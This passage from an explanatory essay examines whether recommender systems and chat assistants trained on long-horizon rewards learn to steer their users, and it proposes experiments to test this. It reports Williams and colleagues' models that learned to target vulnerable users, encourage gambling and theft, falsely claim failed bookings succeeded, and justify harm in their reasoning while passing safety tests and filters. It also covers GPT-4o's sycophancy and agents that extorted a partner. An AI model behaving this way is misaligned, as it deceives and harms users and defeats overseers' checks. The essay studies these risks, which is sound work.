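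Other Kuaishou systems use reinforcement learning or session-level signals without such an explicit aim. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model, aligned with users' preferences by reinforcement learning, that matched the company's existing chain of recommendation models in a one-week test and then took over about a quarter of requests. The version in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), trained on users' feedback, raised likes, follows, comments and forwards by 9.6% to 29.2%. But views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version, giving viewers less chance to develop a taste for them. In *SWIM* (2026), a model trained with session-level signals picks the best of about 70 candidate lists of videos.

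Pinterest, where people collect images, has published a more detailed account of its rewards. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for signs within a session that an occasional user would become a regular one. Of the people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change better than seeing a lot of content did.

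The researchers therefore rewarded each recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed it in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. Because they consider policy gradients hard to train and deploy, they instead trained a model on past sessions to predict this total, and the recommender adds the prediction to its other scores. Repeated retraining could bring such a system close to optimising the whole session, as with YouTube's watch-time predictor, but recommendations would still get no credit for what the user does after the session ends.

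Another of Pinterest's rewards encourages users to take up new interests. If a user engages with an image outside her previous interests, that example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest's engineers wanted to change what people use the service for, but this isn't learned shaping by the definition used here, because the reward arrives as soon as the user engages with the new image. The system would receive the same reward from a user whose interests never changed.

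*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest system that used a longer time horizon. Its model predicts whether people will return to images they have saved, on the same day or within a week. Training on the one-week prediction credits a recommendation with behaviour in later sessions. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

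### Steering, better service or noise

Optimizing over long horizons might lead recommenders to steer people, but it might also stop recommenders from serving clickbait. Wang and colleagues' results partly support the second view. People who clicked a lot or dipped into many topics seemed likely to become regular users, but once the researchers adjusted for how much content people had seen, shallow browsing predicted less future activity.

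Pinterest also began to penalise images that people opened and abandoned almost at once, a reasonable proxy for clickbait. At first, the threshold was one second for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were worsening among less regular users, which the early figures had not shown. After the engineers halved the threshold for that group, total time on the service rose by 0.35% in a month-long test, and users hid or reported fewer images.

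However, a habit that users later regret would also increase retention. The fall in hidden and reported images is better evidence that the service improved, because the reward did not directly include those actions. This evidence is still limited, since people can spend more time than they want on images they have no reason to report.

A recommender can steer people and still serve them well, like the shopping assistant that gives honest advice. In SHPI's example, a customer may be glad to learn that the shop sells more than she thought.

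Noise may prevent many systems from learning either kind of long-term strategy. According to *ConAlign* (2026), which describes another Kuaishou system, most changes to a mature recommender have a negligible or even negative effect on long-term engagement. The gains that companies do publish are small:

| System | Share of users or traffic in the test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User–author value, Kuaishou | 20% | Weekly retention | +0.021% |
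| SWIM, Kuaishou | 5% | Seven-day retention | +0.048% |
| ConAlign, Kuaishou | 10% | Daily active users | +0.069% |
| Session rewards, Wang and colleagues | 1.5% | Weekly active users | about +0.1% |

*SWIM* reports a retention gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.09%, in an app with more than 400 million daily users. Its effect on time spent was clearer, at 0.351%, or about 25 seconds for someone who uses the app two hours a day. These figures compare whole recommenders over days or weeks. A policy gradient would have to detect the effect of a single video on whether someone returns next week, and that effect must usually be far smaller.

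Noise and short credit windows therefore seem the best explanation of how Pinterest's documented session rewards work today, at least for steering across sessions. Wang and colleagues chose session rewards because retention is too sparse, delayed and hard to attribute. The same reasoning does not rule out steering within a session, where rewards are frequent and the credit window is long enough.

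Companies are also working around the noise by turning distant outcomes into signals that arrive earlier, as with *PrefRec*'s learned rewards, SHPI's bonus and Pinterest's one-week predictions. In Wang and colleagues' system, engineers also tune the weights on the forecasts to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. This tuning is a form of selection between models, with a longer horizon than the rewards themselves.

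### The comparison missing from deployment studies

The live tests described here are A/B tests, so a rise in watch time could come from better videos or from a stronger habit. A post-period experiment, which gives both groups the same recommender after the A/B test ends, could help separate the two.

Even a lasting change would show only that users had learned something. To find out whether training on a long return led the recommender to cause the change, a company would have to train two versions with the same network, content, data and kind of reward, extend the credit window to later sessions in only one, and compare what the two groups of users had learned. No published deployment study appears to have done this. The available tests change too much else at once. *OneRec Technical Report* compares a single model with a chain of models, and Pinterest's tests add new rewards rather than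 extending the credit window for an existing one.

The outcomes that companies report also provide little evidence about users' own judgement. Retention figures can't show whether people expected more from the app after a month, trusted its suggestions more or were glad they had spent the extra time on it.

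## Evidence from conversational assistants

Training can credit an assistant's reply with its own rating alone, or also with ratings from the rest of the conversation or from later conversations with the same person. Suppose a reply includes a tip on how to ask clearer questions. The tip makes the reply longer and lowers its rating by 0.3 points. But the user learns from it, which raises the ratings of two later replies in the conversation and ten replies in later conversations by 0.1 points each. The tip then lowers the total by 0.3 points if training counts only the first reply, lowers it by 0.1 if training counts the whole conversation, and raises it by 0.9 if training counts all the conversations. The totals would be the same if the reply had instead taught the user to consult the assistant before every decision, as long as the ratings changed by the same amounts.

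### Credit for one reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The description mentions no reward from later turns in the conversation.

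Crediting one reply doesn't mean ignoring its effect on the other party. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained assistants to act for someone in dealings such as a rental negotiation. A second language model plays the other side, reads the assistant's reply and tries to work out private facts, such as the tenant's budget. The reward for the reply is

$$R = U - 0.5L$$

where $U$ measures progress on the task and $L$ is the share of the private information that the other model could recover, with sensitive facts counting more. Both run from 0 to 1, so a reply that does everything the tenant wanted but gives away half of her secrets scores 0.75. Training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points per reply in the larger models.

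Huang and colleagues call the other side a "fixed, non-learning LLM counterparty" because its parameters never change. It still infers things from the replies it reads, and training selects replies partly for those inferences. Training penalizes a leak immediately, as a proxy for the harm it might do later. But a real landlord might grow suspicious of evasive tenants over several negotiations, which this training cannot take into account.

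### Credit for the rest of the conversation

Rewarding single replies encourages assistants to answer at once when they should first ask a question, according to Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. Their method simulates how the conversation would continue after each possible reply $m$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\; m,\; \text{next } w \text{ turns})\big]$$

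Here $w$ is the number of simulated turns. The score $R^*$ adds success at the task to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. The researchers tried values of $w$ from 1 to 3 and found that 2 gave a good balance between better results and the amount of simulation needed.

In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately and includes steps she didn't ask for, while the other first checks what she needs. The first reply scored higher with a judge that rated only immediate helpfulness, but the second scored much higher when the rest of the conversation was simulated. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, training on such simulations raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

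Most of this gain probably doesn't come from shaping users, because a user who learned nothing would answer a clarifying question just as well. Some participants may also have learned from the questions. One praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". But training used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a user with a goal.

Later work has focused largely on making simulated users more realistic. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on a test of agents that use tools on someone's behalf. An agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. The researchers therefore trained their own simulator on human conversations. It can change its requirements halfway through or fail to answer a clarifying question. An agent trained in conversation with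 this simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

Phan and colleagues also describe an experiment from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which trained assistants in the same way except for the simulator. It tested them on 283 people as well as on other simulators, so at least some of this work checks whether what an assistant learns from simulated users carries over to real ones.

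### Do the simulated users learn?

The simulator in *MIMESIS* is "frozen" during the agent's training, meaning that its parameters are fixed. Each of its messages still depends on the conversation so far, and it writes a private thought about the agent's last reply before answering. Its behaviour can therefore change within a conversation, like that of the fixed-parameter partner that Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort. It retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

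Other recent simulators also simulate only one conversation at a time. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives the simulated user a single high-level goal to pursue until the user ends the conversation or runs out of turns. In *TRACER* (2026), the simulator also scores the user's intent at each turn. The conversation continues until the user "converts" (does what the business wanted), drops out or reaches the turn limit.

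*TRACER* trains the simulator and keeps the assistant fixed. If a company then fixed the simulator and trained an assistant with a reward for conversions, the assistant could learn to raise the user's intent over several turns. This would be a form of within-conversation shaping if the intent score responded to what the assistant had taught the user.

Who scores the result also affects whether training rewards such steering. *CollabLLM*'s mathematics task checks the answer against a reference solution, so convincing the user that a wrong answer is right would not improve the task score. By contrast, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user's own evaluations. Assistants trained this way did better than those trained on an external judge's scores, and their training took much less computation. But an assistant could also raise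 those evaluations by lowering the user's expectations early in a conversation, though the reported improvement does not show that any assistant did this.

### Credit for later conversations

Some researchers have extended training environments to many conversations with the same user. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) give each simulated user three preferences, such as short answers with the main points at the end. The user works through 20 problems with an assistant, one per session. After each session, the assistant writes notes about the user's preferences, and it can read these notes in the next session.

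Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write better notes. A judge scores each note on how fully it covers the preferences that the user had to insist on in the session just finished, so the reward does not depend on later sessions. Good notes should improve later sessions, and they did. Before training, adding a memory to one small model reduced its task success by 1.03%. After training, the same model did 3.43% better with memory than without it.

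Only the assistant learns in this set-up. It finds out the user's three preferences, which stay the same throughout. Mehri and colleagues describe a memory for the assistant but none for the user, so nothing in the design lets her come to trust the assistant more or change how she asks for help.

*Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) comes closer to taking later conversations into account in the reward. It trains a group of agents to decide what to remember and when to use it. Its "delayed cross-session truth reward" means that a decision to store something can earn reward for being useful later. The method creates training data by generating several storylines of connected sessions from one session. If a storyline is fixed in advance, though, the user's later behaviour can't depend on what an assistant taught her.

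| Training | How far the credit reaches | What the other party carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One reply, including what the other side infers from it | Nothing beyond that exchange |
| Wu and colleagues | The next few simulated turns | The text of the conversation |
| Phan and colleagues | The whole conversation | The text of the conversation |
| Mehri and colleagues | The note written after a session | Three fixed preferences |
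| *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* | Later sessions, for decisions about memory | A generated storyline |

None of these methods rewards an assistant for later conversations with a user who learns from earlier ones, so they can't show whether training would lead an assistant to shape people across conversations.

### Training on users' approval

The best-known experiment on manipulation by assistants used very short conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of situation:

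| Environment | The user's situation | Exchanges | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | She is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | 1 | Encourage her |
| Booking-assistance | She wants to book something, but an error she can't see prevents it | 2 | Claim that the booking worked, or talk her out of it |
| Action-advice | She is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the risks |
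| Political-questions | She asks a question that reveals her politics | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round of training, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second.

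The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training, and at the start it almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicine from her workplace, and the trained model told her how to avoid getting caught. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

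At first, all the simulated users rated harmful replies highly. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, so they mixed two kinds of user. Vulnerable users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded validation, while the others came across as independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and acted appropriately with almost everyone else.

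A hypothetical example shows how targeting vulnerable users can raise ratings. Suppose that encouraging a user's gambling raises their rating by 4 points if they are vulnerable and lowers it by 4 points otherwise. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 3.84 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.08.

In one version of the experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the two groups' descriptions differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than when they were described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users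 and 20% of those with the others.

The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the instructions for the simulated ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify vulnerable users even when they are a small group.

Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Ordinary tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

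The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some environments. In the booking-assistance environment, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter missed this subtler behaviour even though its instructions included the fact that users couldn't see the error.

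Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When asked to think before replying to a vulnerable user, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for her own good.

### Reading a user and changing her

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model gives one reply and receives one rating, so it has no later reward to increase. It identifies the user's type and would learn to do so even if users never changed, so this behavior is not learned shaping.

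The booking-assistance case is mostly similar. A user who believes the lie gives a good rating straight away. Her false belief may also keep her rating of the next reply from dropping, but the lie would be rewarded even without this effect.

Action-advice is closer to learned shaping. The user asks whether to try something harmful, like online gambling, and the reply affects how likely she is to do it. The simulation then adds what she did to the conversation. If she took the harmful action, she has a good experience and may rate the next reply more highly. Training scores whole conversations, so the first reply also gets credit for the second rating.

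If we count persuasion as learning, this is shaping across one step, because the reply changes what the user believes about the risks and that change brings a later reward. But the first rating may also have favoured a reassuring answer. To separate these two effects, the researchers would have had to train another model on users whose decisions didn't respond to advice. They also wrote the good experience into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

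Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as changes in her values. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They think this was because the training method was not good enough at longer horizons. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can learn to exploit a user's ratings, but weak evidence about what long-term training would do.

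### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The mechanism resembles the one in therapy-talk, because users can reward a flattering answer immediately. In its account, OpenAI gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people, but it also doesn't report a test that would have detected this.

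The extra reward probably wasn't the only cause of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. That version predated the April update that added the new signal.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if long-term satisfaction became part of the training reward, it would also extend the credit window, and an assistant could earn reward for teaching people to depend on it.

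Longer-term behaviour had already influenced which version OpenAI released. Before the launch, the company tested several candidates on small groups of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people given the winning version liked its answers more and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off about that version, but OpenAI released it anyway.

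The company used a retention measure to help select between models, but people may have come back simply because they enjoyed the flattery. Nothing published shows that the chosen version did well because of what its users had learned. The rollback is therefore a clear case of a company over-rewarding immediate approval, but only a possible case of selecting a model for how it shaped its users.

### What memory would change

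Memory lets an assistant treat people differently based on earlier conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, used in many products, which puts all the stored notes about a user in the prompt with her new question. ChatGPT may save a note at any turn, while Claude saves notes at the end of a session.

Memory of a user gives a policy the information it needs to steer each user differently, but it doesn't by itself extend the reward to later conversations. If training still scores each reply separately, memory mainly helps the assistant work out what this user will approve of. The descriptions of vulnerable users in therapy-talk took the form of such a memory, and the experiment with favourite colours suggests that even a harmless-looking note could serve as a cue.

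*PersistBench* tests whether stored notes make assistants more sycophantic or affect answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory worsened the effects of sycophancy, but says it has no evidence of a broad increase.

Assistants can also update their model of a user without being retrained. The method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) learns a summary of the user's preferences from their feedback and uses it to select which memories to retrieve.

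### What live feedback would change

Live ratings come from people who continue to learn between conversations, so past influence could affect the reward even if each rating counted towards only one reply. For example, 50% of new users might give flattering answers a thumbs-up, but 60% might do so after a month of being flattered. If a company then retrained its model on the later ratings, flattery would earn more reward than before, even though the first month's replies got no credit for changing users' preferences.

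*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* criticizes OpenAI for never promising to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only for assessment. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The announcement does not specify whether OpenAI only monitors those measures, uses them to choose between finished models, or uses them as rewards during training.

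### What retention would change

OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT each day, week or month, and treats this as a sign that the product is useful. It also says that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in the product often means it has worked. But the number of users matters commercially. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT pointed employees in October 2025 to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

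These documents show that the company values return visits, and the April release shows that return visits can influence its choice of model. The documents do not show that the company has trained a model with return visits as a reward.

Such a reward might favour flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI felt surer they were right and were less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use it again. But what people say after one experiment may not match what they do over a year, and some might stop trusting an assistant that always agreed with them.

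### Following users over time

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* concludes that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence social and emotional outcomes. The research included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already struggling may also have used ChatGPT more.

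OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week. The 0.15% share is far below the 2% in therapy-talk, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting would disappear with even smaller groups. Attached users also would not necessarily reward harmful advice.

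The other studies with real users covered much less time. Mehri and colleagues followed 19 people through three consecutive sessions and found that an assistant with memory improved the collaboration. In the study by Wu and colleagues, each participant had one conversation of at least eight turns. Ratings of the assistant trained on simulated continuations rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the original model fell in the later turns. People may have been learning to work with the better assistant, or their documents may have been turning out well.

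None of these studies tracked how people's trust or the way they wrote prompts changed over months. Such data would be valuable, but even a large change could be incidental rather than something the assistant learned to cause. For example, a lonely person might grow attached to an assistant trained only to maximize the reward for each single reply.

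## Tests that would reveal learned shaping

In research that UCLA Anderson Review describes, people's use of search engines hardly changed for about 20 weeks after they adopted a language model, then fell 21.7% relative to the average before adoption. The researchers interpret the delay as a learning period, in which people may have been finding out which questions a chatbot handled well. Users apparently learned something that changed their behaviour a lot, but the same decline could have followed if developers had trained all the chatbots on single replies, with no reward for later outcomes.

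Higher retention alone doesn't show that a system has learned to shape its users, since people also return to a video app more often when its videos improve or a rival raises its prices. A field experiment can show what users learned from a system, but finding out whether training favoured a choice because of what users learned from it usually requires changing the training.

### Measuring what users have learned

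Suppose a company randomly splits its users into two groups and shows one the striking item from the habit example and the other an ordinary item. In the next session, both groups get an ordinary item. With $a = 0.5$, the group that saw the striking item stays 2.5 minutes longer. Since the system treats both groups alike in that session, the difference must come from a change the first session made in the users.

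Google's search-advertising group used this design to study how people's readiness to click on ads changes with experience. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes an experiment with three periods. In the pre-period, both groups get the same system so that the researchers can check that the groups are comparable. The groups then get different systems, usually for about three months. In the post-period, both get the same system again, and the researchers measure any remaining differences between them.

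It is hard to measure users' learning by running an ordinary A/B test for longer and watching how the gap between the groups changes, because the gap also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system. These changes can be larger than the effect of users' learning, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for them with statistical models.

A post-period takes months to produce a result, so the researchers added a "cookie-day" experiment, named after the small files that identify a browser. Each day, a new random set of browsers gets the new system for that day only, after having had the old one almost all the time. Comparing them with browsers that have had the new system throughout shows what people have learned so far from continued exposure. In the habit example with $a = 0.05$, users on their eleventh day of striking items would stay for 8 minutes,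 while those seeing one for the first time would stay for 6.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curves that shared a single learning rate fitted the changes reasonably well. The habit formula produces a curve of the same shape. After $k$ striking items, the gap between experienced and new users is $5\big(1-(1-a)^k\big)$ minutes, so a company that measured the gap on several days could estimate $a$.

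The group's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), concludes that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked drove these changes. Quality here means how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was. The researchers considered whether the changes were only an artifact of studying browsers that keep their cookies for a long time. They thought this unlikely because it would not explain why ad quality predicted the changes, and because they had run negative controls and checked that larger treatments had larger effects.

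Acting on the results, Google changed its ad-ranking auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short test might have made showing more ads look better, because it would not have measured how people learn to ignore them.

These experiments are strong evidence that users learn from an automated system and that a company can profit from taking this into account. They are not evidence of learned shaping, because the effect did not emerge from training a system to maximise a long-horizon return. Engineers measured users' learning, modelled it and wrote it into the system's objective.

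### Later versions and their blind spots

In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Microsoft researchers later tried to detect users' learning in an ordinary A/B test by looking for changes over time in the gap between the two groups. In one example, the treatment group saw a special page about new features when they first opened an application after an update, while the control group saw the usual page with a small notice. Later launches were the same for everyone, which created something like a post-period. With about 300,000 people in each group, the effect on page views shrank rapidly, and by the end of the third week neither the effect nor any further learning was statistically significant. The special page had no detectable lasting effect on page views, though people may still have remembered the new features.

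A simple trend like this is open to Hohnhold and colleagues' objection that the gap can change for reasons other than learning. It works best when the difference in treatment ends soon, as it does here.

Another difficulty is that some users leave. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 experiments in which a streaming service put an advertisement between streams. People clicked more at first, then got used to the ads, and some gave up the service. A standard analysis of the first week estimated an effect of +0.32 on ad clicks. The long-term effect among people who stayed was only +0.02, and total future clicks, counting the people who left, fell by 0.70. In the habit example, if a quarter of the striking item's audience quit before the next session, those who remained would still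 average 10.5 minutes, but the average for the whole original group would be about 7.9, slightly below the 8 minutes from ordinary items.

Simionato and colleagues also get more precise estimates from a short experiment by using people who join on different days. People who joined on Monday have had three days' exposure by Thursday, and people who joined on Tuesday have had it by Friday. The method compares each group with people who have just joined and gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. The researchers tested it in simulations that added artificial effects to 14 days of records from 41,768 users. Its confidence intervals were half as wide as those of the cookie-day comparison, an improvement that would take about four times as many users in an ordinary experiment. Because the effects were artificial, the results concern the statistics and provide no new evidence about how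 people learn.

Even with these refinements, a recommender that uses people's histories will treat the two groups differently in the post-period, because their histories differ under the same program. The remaining gap then reflects both what users learned about the system and the data it collected on them. A company could switch personalisation off for the post-period, or base everyone's recommendations on records from before the experiment. For an assistant, it could disable stored notes and start new conversations. These changes may surprise users who are used to a personal service, but they would affect both groups.

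### How many people a field test needs

Real session lengths vary for many reasons. Suppose their standard deviation $\sigma$ is 20 minutes, twice the figure in the earlier examples. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. To detect a difference of $d$ minutes in either direction, each group then needs about

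$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| What users saw before the shared session | Learning rate $a$ | Extra minutes in the shared session | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One striking item | 0.5 | 2.5 | about 1,000 |
| One striking item | 0.05 | 0.25 | about 100,000 |
| Thirty striking items, one per session | 0.05 | 3.9 | about 400 |

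Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many people. Long treatments are valuable when people learn slowly, because the small effects of thirty sessions add up to one that is easy to detect. But a difference measured after thirty sessions doesn't show which of the system's choices caused it.

The training algorithm faces the same noise. If it evaluated one striking item by the next session alone, it would need a similar amount of data to determine reliably that the item helped. But it does not have to meet a 5% threshold, and it can accumulate weak evidence over many updates. It may also have far more data than an auditor. An auditor with 5,000 people in each group would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the slow learners' quarter-minute difference, while a company with 5 million in each group could detect a difference of about two seconds. If a small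 audit finds no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that training missed it. The evidence is stronger if the company's own tests on millions of users find no effect, because training on the same users would have had little signal to learn from.

### Retraining on frozen users

The most direct test is to train the system several times on simulated users who learn and several times on frozen users, keeping everything else the same. With two sessions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the variety bonus used earlier, the system should open with the striking item 56% of the time after training on learners and 12% of the time after training on frozen users. If training selected the item only for its immediate appeal, the two figures should be the same.

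The relevant sample size here is the number of training runs. A developer can run a finished policy many times to measure almost exactly how often it shows the item, but another training run with a different random start might produce a different policy. If that rate varied across training runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the formula above would call for about four runs of each kind. A careful developer would do more, because the formula underestimates how many are needed when the number is this small.

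Results from too few runs can mislead. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' control experiment on the game of chicken, the better-informed player came out ahead in four of five runs, but this lead turned out to reflect the players' initial habits. If a coin toss had decided each run, that player would have won at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

The frozen users also need the same range of learning states as the learners. The developer can record the states that occur in the runs with learners and give each frozen user a state drawn from that record. Both systems then serve beginners and regulars equally often, but only the learners' states respond to what the system does. Frozen users should still change in other ways, such as finishing a series or getting tired, or the test will count the effects of those changes as learning.

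A user who is talking to an assistant is harder to freeze, because she has to remember the conversation to continue it. A developer could let a simulated user remember the words while holding her trust and her skill at writing prompts fixed. This is difficult when a language model plays the user, since it may infer from the transcript that the assistant is unreliable and act on that. Freezing the user between conversations is simpler, because each new conversation can start from the same stored state.

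The main weakness of this test is the simulator. A difference between the two sets of runs would show that the training method learns to shape users who follow the simulated update rule, but real people may learn more slowly or learn different things. Measurements from field experiments can make the simulation more realistic. For example, a developer who has estimated $a$ from a cookie-day experiment can use that value instead of guessing.

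### Changing the window and the speed of learning

A developer can also gradually vary the conditions for shaping and check whether the system's behaviour changes at the expected points. The table below gives the striking item's total effect on the undiscounted return, in minutes.

| | No later sessions counted | One | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users never learn ($a = 0$)** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
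| **Users learn slowly ($a = 0.05$)** | −2 | −1.75 | −0.87 | +1.21 |
| **Users learn fast ($a = 0.5$)** | −2 | +0.5 | +2.84 | +3.0 |

A system that has learned to shape its users should favour the striking item where the number is positive and avoid it elsewhere. For users who learn slowly, it should switch when the return covers about ten later sessions. Few other explanations would predict that the switch depends in this way on both the credit window and the users' learning rate.

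A developer can vary only the credit window, training versions whose returns stop at the end of the session or continue for various numbers of later sessions. This is the easiest retraining test to run on real users, because it needs no simulator and no control over how people learn. But a longer return rewards any action with delayed benefits. A recommender might save a good video for tomorrow, or ask about a user's tastes so that it can make better suggestions next week. Both would become more common with a longer window even if users never learned anything about the system. In a simulation, the developer can check for such effects by repeating the test with users who don't learn, because any change in behaviour there can't come from shaping their learning.

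It can also be hard to change only the window. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper and naive learner differed in more than how far ahead their returns reached and what they could observe. The shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, it had a much tighter limit on how far its policy could move in one update, and its training gave far less weight to errors in predicting the return. The shaper had to predict returns that ranged from a whole trial down to a single reward, and without the lower weight, its early errors would have dominated the rest of its training. A fair comparison might tune each version separately, with equal effort, and report how much the results depend on those settings.

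Varying how fast users learn corresponds to moving down a column. With unlimited sessions and a discount factor of 0.9, the striking item should become worthwhile once $a$ exceeds about 0.074. This test separates the effect of users' learning from most other delayed benefits. For example, asking users about their tastes helps about as much when their habits never change. Faster learners also end up with different habits, so the system spends more of its training with regulars, which could confound the test. The developer can check for this by varying the users' starting habits separately.

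Nobody can set $a$ for a real person, and comparing groups who learn at different speeds is risky because they may differ in other ways. New users, for example, probably learn faster than old ones but also want different things. An experimenter could instead change what people are able to learn. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants relied much more on a helpful model than on an unhelpful one only when they saw the correct answers. A developer could randomly assign users to receive such feedback or not, train a separate assistant on each group, and test whether the one trained on users with feedback does more to earn trust through accuracy. The feedback might also change users' immediate ratings, so the developer would need to compare those separately.

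### Replacing the user before the investment pays

In another version of the experiment, users learn normally, but after some sessions a new user may replace the old one. The new user's rewards then count toward the same return, so what the old user learned no longer adds to it. In the two-session example with a discount factor of 0.9, the item loses 2 minutes at first and gains 2.25 discounted minutes later, so training should drop it once the chance of replacement exceeds one in nine. Context swapping, the remedy for hidden incentives described earlier, uses a similar idea to remove an incentive rather than detect it.

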